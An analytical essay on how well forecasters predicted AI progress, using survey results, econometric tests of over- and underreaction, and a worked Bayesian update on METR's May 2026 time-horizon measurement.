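| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes depended on the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models, so they are not independent evidence. If an observer who had trusted the groups equally counted them as one surprise, with a typical ratio of 2.8, the experts would now get 74% of the weight. Treating the outcomes as independent would mean multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65, and the experts would get 98%.

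That extra weight should apply only to questions about AI. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both had been too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Someone who responded to the AI results by expecting faster progress in every technology would have made their climate forecasts worse.

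Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the trend line. Observers checking their own record should therefore compare it with a trend line as well as with other people's forecasts.

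People's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, including the risk from AI. With only 38 questions, a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed, but so far short-run accuracy is little help in deciding whose view of existential risk to trust.

The superforecasters had recent evidence that their forecasts of AI progress could be too low. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, superforecasters in Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 contest expected the best score on MATH in June 2022 to be about 13% and thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50%. On MMLU, they expected 57% and the result was 68%.

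Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH, but made new forecasts in mid-2022 for the following July. This time the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his predicted range and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. The tournament began in June 2022, and its superforecasters still gave the eventual MATH outcome only a 9.3% chance. Steinhardt seems to have learned more from the first miss than superforecasters did as a group, but the comparison is only suggestive, because the tournament's superforecasters may not have been the same people who entered the earlier contest and they were forecasting further ahead.

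Talking to one another didn't reliably improve the forecasts. The organisers hoped that experts and superforecasters would converge on good predictions, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they didn't. A reader of the Planned Obsolescence post noticed that the experts' forecasts of the cost of the largest AI training run in 2030 began well above the superforecasters' and came down after discussion. The reader thought that even the experts' first forecasts were too low. If so, listening to the superforecasters made the experts less accurate.

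### The AI Digest survey

The AI Digest's 421 respondents forecast benchmark results better, although only a year ahead. They could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer. If those ranges were well calibrated, about 80% of them should have contained it.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
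| RE-Bench (1 matches a human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The shares average 77%, so the respondents who gave ranges were not badly overconfident. Only about a third of the people who answered each question gave one, and everyone was forecasting the same seven outcomes, so the average could be quite different in another year. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review, which doubled the median's error. The 86% in the table may still refer to the lower figure.

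Revenue was the worst miss, but part of it came from old information. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies 3.4-fold growth from the survey's figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion. The outcome was 1.9 times the median forecast. The old starting figure accounts for a factor of roughly 1.36, and underestimated growth for a factor of roughly 1.4. Someone who blamed the whole miss on their view of AI growth would correct that view about twice as much as they should.

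For at least some respondents, the Cybench miss is also a reason to revise their expectations about what companies choose to publish, and has little to do with how capable they thought AI would become. Many of those who explained their answers expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because high scores would bring more scrutiny.

Respondents with early and late timelines were almost equally accurate. On the benchmark questions, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 averaged −0.014, and the rest averaged +0.059. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. A gap at least as large as the one between the two averages would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

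### Do revisions predict errors?

If forecasters respond to news by the right amount, nobody should be able to predict their remaining error from the direction in which they have just moved. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, turned this into a regression:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

Suppose a forecaster raises an estimate by 10 points. If b is 0.5, the outcome will on average be 5 points above the new forecast, so the forecaster should have moved 15 points and has underreacted. If b is −0.2, the outcome will on average be 2 points below it, so the forecaster should have moved only 8 points and has overreacted.

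In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath overshot after the o3 announcement. It moved by about 40% of the final score and ended up 10% too high, a ratio of −0.25, so a revision three-quarters as large would have been right. But one observation can't show that forecasters habitually overshoot, and the people who answered after the announcement may not be the ones who answered before it.

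Economic surveys have much longer records. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that b was about 1.2 for the consensus forecast of American inflation, so the consensus moved less than half as far as it should have. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) ran the regression on 22 forecast series, for both the consensus and individual forecasters. The consensus coefficient was positive for 17 of the series, and the individual coefficient was negative for 14.

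| Forecast | b for the consensus | b for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of nominal GDP | +0.56 | −0.22 |
| Industrial production | +0.71 | −0.16 |
| Unemployment rate | +0.82 | +0.34 |
| Federal government consumption | −0.43 | −0.59 |

For GDP and industrial production, the consensus underreacted to news while individual forecasters typically overreacted. The other two rows are exceptions, since individuals underreacted on unemployment and even the consensus overreacted on federal spending.

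### How a slow panel can have jumpy members

Averaging explains how both patterns can appear together. Suppose a panel expects a score of 50% and the actual score will be 58%. Each forecaster gets a private clue equal to the true change plus random error. The errors vary as much as the changes forecasters usually see, so the update weight is 0.5.

With many forecasters, the errors cancel and the average clue is 8 points. Each person raises their forecast by half of their own clue, so the consensus rises by only 4 points, to 54%. The outcome is another 4 points higher, so b equals 1. The panel seems to update very slowly, although every member has updated correctly. Extremizing corrects the same caution in a pooled probability.

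Now suppose that each forecaster reacts 50% more than they should, which is about the overreaction that Bordalo and colleagues estimate. Each moves their forecast by 75% of their clue, and the consensus rises by 6 points. It is still 2 points too low, so b is +1/3 for the panel. A forecaster whose clue was 8 points also moves by 6, but should have moved by 4. Their forecast is on average 2 points too high, so b is −1/3 for individuals.

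The effect should be weaker when the news is a public benchmark score, because every forecaster sees the same error and averaging can't remove it. If they also all read the score the same way, b will be the same for the panel as for its members. A positive b for the consensus would then mean that individual forecasters had underreacted, or that some hadn't heard about the result.

Typing errors can also look like overreaction in the regression. If a panellist types 60% instead of 50%, the slip adds 10 points to the revision and takes 10 points off the later error. Bordalo and colleagues guarded against this by using revisions for one date to predict errors for another, and still found overreaction. When a regression pools all forecasters, lasting differences between optimists and pessimists can look like underreaction. Allowing for those differences raised the number of series with a negative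 individual coefficient from 14 to 16.

A long run of surprises in one direction is a bigger problem for AI. If progress beats everyone's expectations three years in a row, forecasters will raise their estimates each year and still be too low, so b will be positive even if each revision was reasonable given what people knew. Some of the American economic series go back to 1968 and include booms and recessions, but most forecasts of AI benchmarks date from a few years in which scores rose very quickly, so an apparent underreaction to AI news could partly be bad luck.

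The strength of the evidence may also matter. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they will overreact to a small rise on a familiar benchmark and underreact to a result that nobody thought possible. A single value of b for both kinds of news could be near zero, which would hide both mistakes.

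### Movement and uncertainty

The regression needs outcomes, which may be decades away. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test that needs only a series of probabilities from the same person. People who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. The test compares two quantities:

movement = sum of the squared changes in probability

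uncertainty = p(1 − p)

Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. To see why, suppose a forecaster goes from p to q. A little algebra gives:

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − q)

As with conditional forecasts, the possible values of q have to average to p, so the whole expression averages to zero.

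Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2030. A company announces a very high score on a research benchmark, and the forecaster moves to 60%. An independent tester then gets a lower score, and the forecaster drops to 40%. Movement, the sum of the squared changes, is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20. Uncertainty has risen by 0.08, from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The forecaster has changed their mind a lot and is less certain than at the start. Because uncertainty rose, its fall counts as −0.08, and movement exceeds it by 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28.

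### Why one episode can't convict a forecaster

A perfect forecaster could follow the same path, even though it looks like overreaction. Suppose that before the announcement the forecaster saw a one-in-three chance of a high score, and that a low score would have ruled the claim out. Suppose also that, after a high score, the independent test was equally likely to move them to 40% or to 80%. These forecasts are consistent, because a one-in-three chance of 60% and a two-in-three chance of 0% average to 20%, and 40% and 80% average to 60%.

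| Path | Chance | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 0% | 4 in 6 | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| 20%, 60%, 40% | 1 in 6 | 0.20 | −0.08 | +0.28 |
| 20%, 60%, 80% | 1 in 6 | 0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |

The differences, weighted by their probabilities, add up to zero, as they should. This forecaster makes no mistakes but still goes from 20% to 60% and back to 40% one time in six. Someone who examined only that episode would accuse them of overreacting.

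A single series of forecasts can be suspicious if it swings enough. Augenblick and Rabin's limits imply that a Bayesian who starts at 20% and eventually learns the answer has less than a 5% chance of total movement (the sum of squared changes) above about 2.2. It would take 14 swings between 20% and 60% to reach that figure.

No single series of forecasts can show that someone moved too little. Suppose a forecaster gives a benchmark record a 50% chance of lasting another ten months, with the same risk of it being broken each month. If the record survives, the forecaster's probability rises to 100% in steps of 4 to 7 points. Total movement is only 0.026, while uncertainty falls by 0.25. The forecaster appears to have moved too little, but every update was correct. In the other half of cases, someone breaks the record and the forecaster's probability drops to zero in one large step.

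A fair test therefore combines many questions. Augenblick and Rabin suggest relying on the average only once total movement reaches at least 3. A question that starts at 20% should produce movement of 0.16 by the time it resolves, so the test needs about 19 such questions, or 12 that start at 50%. The test needs more questions if several of them depend on the release of the same model.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved unusually far on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a lasting habit. Careless answers are unlikely to explain the excess, because movement was only 8% too high in a simulation where a forecaster's reported probability varied at random over a range of about 20 points.

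Excess movement can come from giving new evidence too much weight or from forgetting the reasons for an earlier view, and the test doesn't distinguish between them. Forecasters who overweight new evidence should make smaller updates, while those who forget their reasons should reread them before updating. The test also misses some obvious errors. A forecaster who starts every question at 50% and always moves to 75% is biased, but the formula gives zero for any move that starts from 50%.

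### Checking forecasts of distant events

Checking a change in someone's expected date for general AI also requires knowing how uncertain they were, because a ten-year change could be far too large or quite modest. If the forecaster states a range as well as a date, the squared change should on average match the fall in variance. For example, a standard deviation of 20 years is a variance of 400. The square of a ten-year change is 100, so such changes should on average reduce the variance to 300, which is a standard deviation of about 17 years. If a forecaster keeps moving the date by ten years and the range never narrows, the moves are probably too large or the range was too narrow to begin with.

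The same approach suits LEAP's question about 2040, because panellists gave a probability for each of the scale's ten levels. The institute could add up each panellist's movement and uncertainty across those levels without waiting for 2040.

It could also check whether one revision predicts the next. If the people who raised their forecasts in spring 2026 tend to raise them again in later surveys, they are probably updating too slowly. If they tend to lower them again, they overreacted in 2026 or gave a noisy answer, and asking the same question twice within a short time would help show which.

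## A worked case: METR's time-horizon result of May 2026

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its time-horizon chart. The model's horizon at 80% success was 3 hours 6 minutes, compared with a previous record of about 1.5 hours. Three days later, LEAP closed a survey that asked for the longest such horizon by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, which the new record had nearly reached with more than seven months left.

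### How METR calculates a horizon

METR gives each model about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, METR estimates its length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and that AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

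METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is task length, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Mythos's 50% horizon was about 16 hours, roughly five times its 80% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.85. On that curve, the model would complete about 64% of eight-hour tasks.

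The 50% figure got most of the attention. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that 50% success is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. The 80% horizon partly addresses the first objection. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, but the 80% horizon lies well within the range of its tasks.

### How large the surprise was

The rise from 1.5 to 3.1 hours is log₂(3.1/1.5), or 1.05 doublings. Experts expected 1.18 doublings by the end of the year, superforecasters 1.22 and the public 1. The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months. That matches the average rate since 2019 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), but is much slower than the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo estimated in spring 2026.

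The May result should be compared with what forecasters expected by May, which the LEAP survey didn't cover. If they expected steady growth from the survey's launch on 20 April, they would have expected 0.08 doublings by 8 May, or a horizon of 1.6 hours, and the surprise would be 0.96 doublings. Subtracting the year-end forecast instead would give a surprise of −0.13 doublings, which would wrongly suggest that Mythos fell short of expectations.

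Steady growth is an assumption, and some panellists probably expected faster growth. Anthropic had launched Mythos on 7 April, so people who followed the news knew that a stronger model had yet to be measured. A panellist who expected it to reach 2.5 hours would have been off by only 0.31 doublings.

### Setting the noise

METR (2026) puts the usual error range at about a factor of two in each direction. If that range is a 95% interval and also applies to the 80% horizon, the standard deviation is 1/1.96 ≈ 0.51 doublings, and N is 0.26. Both conditions are assumptions; the published intervals mostly describe 50% horizons.

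Recent intervals have been wider. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. These intervals imply standard deviations of about 0.9 doublings, so doubling the noise estimate to 1.02 is a realistic test.

Some of the error comes from the shape of the curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. METR (2026) illustrates this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were strictly better than the real ones. Across recent models, reasonable alternative curves raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

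Errors in the task lengths probably push the 80% horizon down too. METR found that 80% of individual human completion times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and thinks correcting for this would raise 80% horizons by perhaps 20%. An observer forecasting METR's published figure should not correct for either bias, because both also affected the 1.5-hour record from which the panel started. Alexander Barry commented that METR had tested an early version of Mythos that seemed notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched, so the best model in May may have been better than the score suggests.

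### Setting the prior uncertainty

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives group medians for this question but no spread of individual forecasts. The prediction market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* offers a rough substitute for that spread. In December 2025, it gave a 16% chance to a 50% horizon below 6 hours, 28% to 6–8 hours, 25% to 8–12 hours, 17% to 12–16 hours and 15% to anything longer. The middle half runs from about 6.6 to 13.5 hours, just over one doubling, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.76 doublings and a variance (V) of 0.58.

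Subtracting an N of 0.26 for the noise in the published figure leaves a V of 0.32. This V is still an assumption, since the market was for a different success rate and a date eight months away. An observer who already knew that Mythos existed might have been less uncertain about its score. Halving V would lower the final forecast from 4.9 hours to 4.4.

### The new forecast for the end of 2026

The update weight is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.26), or 0.55. Multiplying it by the surprise of 0.96 gives 0.53 doublings, which the observer adds to the experts' 1.18. The new forecast is 1.71 doublings above 1.5 hours, or 4.9 hours. The update doesn't change the expected growth for the rest of the year.

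The table changes one assumption at a time. The assumption in the disagreement row is that half of the market's variance comes from disagreement between forecasters, which is about the average share in LEAP's numerical questions, and that all of this disagreement is about METR's measurement rather than the model's ability.

| Assumption changed | V | N | Update weight | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
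|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 4.9 hours |
| Standard deviation of the noise doubles | 0.32 | 1.04 | 0.24 | 4.0 hours |
| Forecasters disagree about the measurement | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 3.5 hours |
| Observer expected 2.5 hours from Mythos | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 3.8 hours |

The source of the disagreement affects the forecast more than doubling the noise does. The observer's total uncertainty is the same in the first and third rows, but the forecast rises by 1.5 hours in the first and hardly at all in the third. The third row is an extreme case because it assumes that forecasters disagreed only about METR's tasks, when they surely also disagreed about how fast AI was improving.

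The formula also leaves out a lower limit in LEAP's question. The question is about the longest horizon achieved by the end of the year, so the answer can't be below 3.1 hours unless METR revises the result. If the observer's forecast was a bell curve centred on 3.4 hours, with the market's standard deviation of 0.76 doublings, it put a 43% chance on answers below 3.1 hours. Ruling those out raises the median to 4.6 hours, however noisy the measurement was. The lower forecasts in the table could therefore be right about underlying ability but are probably too low for the published record. In May, about 5 hours was a reasonable forecast for the year-end record.

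### Two observers of research automation

The time horizon is only indirect evidence about whether AI will automate AI research by 2030. Suppose two observers both start with a 20% probability that it will. The first thinks the time horizon tracks research ability closely, and would have expected the May horizon to be half a doubling longer if AI will automate AI research by 2030 than if it won't. The second would have expected a difference of only a tenth of a doubling. Both differences are assumptions, and both observers expected 0.08 doublings on average.

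The earlier formula for two theories that predict different scores gives the change in log-odds, with surprise measured from the midpoint of the two predictions. For the first observer, the change is (0.5/0.58) × 0.81 = 0.70, a likelihood ratio of about 2. For the second, it is (0.1/0.58) × 0.93 = 0.16, a ratio of about 1.2.

| Observer | Before | After, usual noise | After, noise doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
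| Thinks the measure tracks research closely | 20% | 34% | 25% |
| Thinks it tracks research poorly | 20% | 23% | 21% |

Doubling the noise removes almost two-thirds of the first observer's update. The second observer's update was already small, and it shrinks by less than two percentage points.

METR's own account of the measure gives the second observer reasons for doubt. The tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over, because the remaining failures may be more complex and take people longer to fix. To estimate a research speed-up from a horizon, METR would need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its work. The first observer can reply that machine learning and software engineering are a large part of AI research, and that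 METR's measure at least tracks improvement in those skills over many years.

### What the panel still disagreed about

All three LEAP groups expected a horizon of 3 to 3.5 hours at the end of 2026. Asked when AI would achieve 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more, the groups gave median dates of 2030, 2028 and 2037. The table converts both sets of answers into doubling times, using the middle of each year as the eight-hour date.

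| Group | Doubling time implied until the end of 2026 | Median date for eight hours | Doubling time implied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.1 months | 2030 | 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 6.9 months | 2028 | 15 months |
| Public | 8.4 months | 2037 | 89 months |

Taken together, the medians imply that progress would slow sharply in 2027. The experts' medians imply that each doubling would take almost five times as long as before. Some panellists may have expected a slowdown, perhaps because they thought the easiest gains would run out. Others may have answered the two questions without checking whether their answers were consistent. The wording "eight hours or more" could also have led some to imagine much longer tasks. The medians may come from different people, so they don't show how many panellists held inconsistent views.

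The May result could do little to settle this disagreement because all three groups had made similar forecasts for 2026. But it did make the later dates harder to defend. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.37 doublings. At the pace the experts had forecast for 2026, that would take less than ten months, until about February 2027, so anyone who still said 2030 needed a reason to expect a slowdown soon.

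### METR's figures in November

METR updated its measurements on 20 November in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and the exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

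Comparing this with the forecast of 4.9 hours requires converting it to an 80% horizon. If a working week means 40 hours at 50% success, and the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, the 80% horizon is roughly 8 hours. Naam says that benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times the 16 minutes that AI manages on real tasks at OpenAI, and 41 times the nine minutes at Google. As a rough check, those ratios imply estimates of about 9 hours and 6 hours.

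The calculated forecast was therefore probably too low, with more than a month of the year still to go. Reducing the weight on the May result explains part of the gap, since applying the whole surprise to the forecast would have given 6.6 hours. The assumed pace matters more, because keeping the weight at 0.55 but assuming a doubling every four months from May would have given 8.9 hours. The observer couldn't have used the May score to tell which pace was right. Over 18 days the two paces predict almost the same horizon, and the earlier formula gives a likelihood ratio between them of only about 1.1. To judge the pace, the observer needed to compare many models over several years and take seriously the signs that growth had sped up since 2024.

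If the estimates near eight hours are right, the median expert's date of 2030 was more than three years too late, and the public's was more than ten years too late. The comparison is inexact because a horizon on the new November tasks isn't quite what the panel forecast in spring. METR may also soon run out of tasks again. A reply in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests that METR may be unable to tell whether a horizon exceeds about 200 hours. A horizon of 40 hours that doubled every 3.6 months would reach 200 hours in about eight months.

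The November evidence also helps explain why the two observers of research automation disagreed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The curve for Mythos would predict about 80% on three-hour tasks and 70% on six-hour ones. METR's measure therefore poorly predicted how often AI would succeed at OpenAI's research tasks, but it correctly indicated that success on longer tasks was rising quickly.

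Judgment remains a weakness for AI models. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closer to what both observers want to know. It randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment was a small pilot with one easily scored task, so it provides little evidence about choosing research questions. But it measures the help that researchers get from AI without converting a time horizon into a speed-up.
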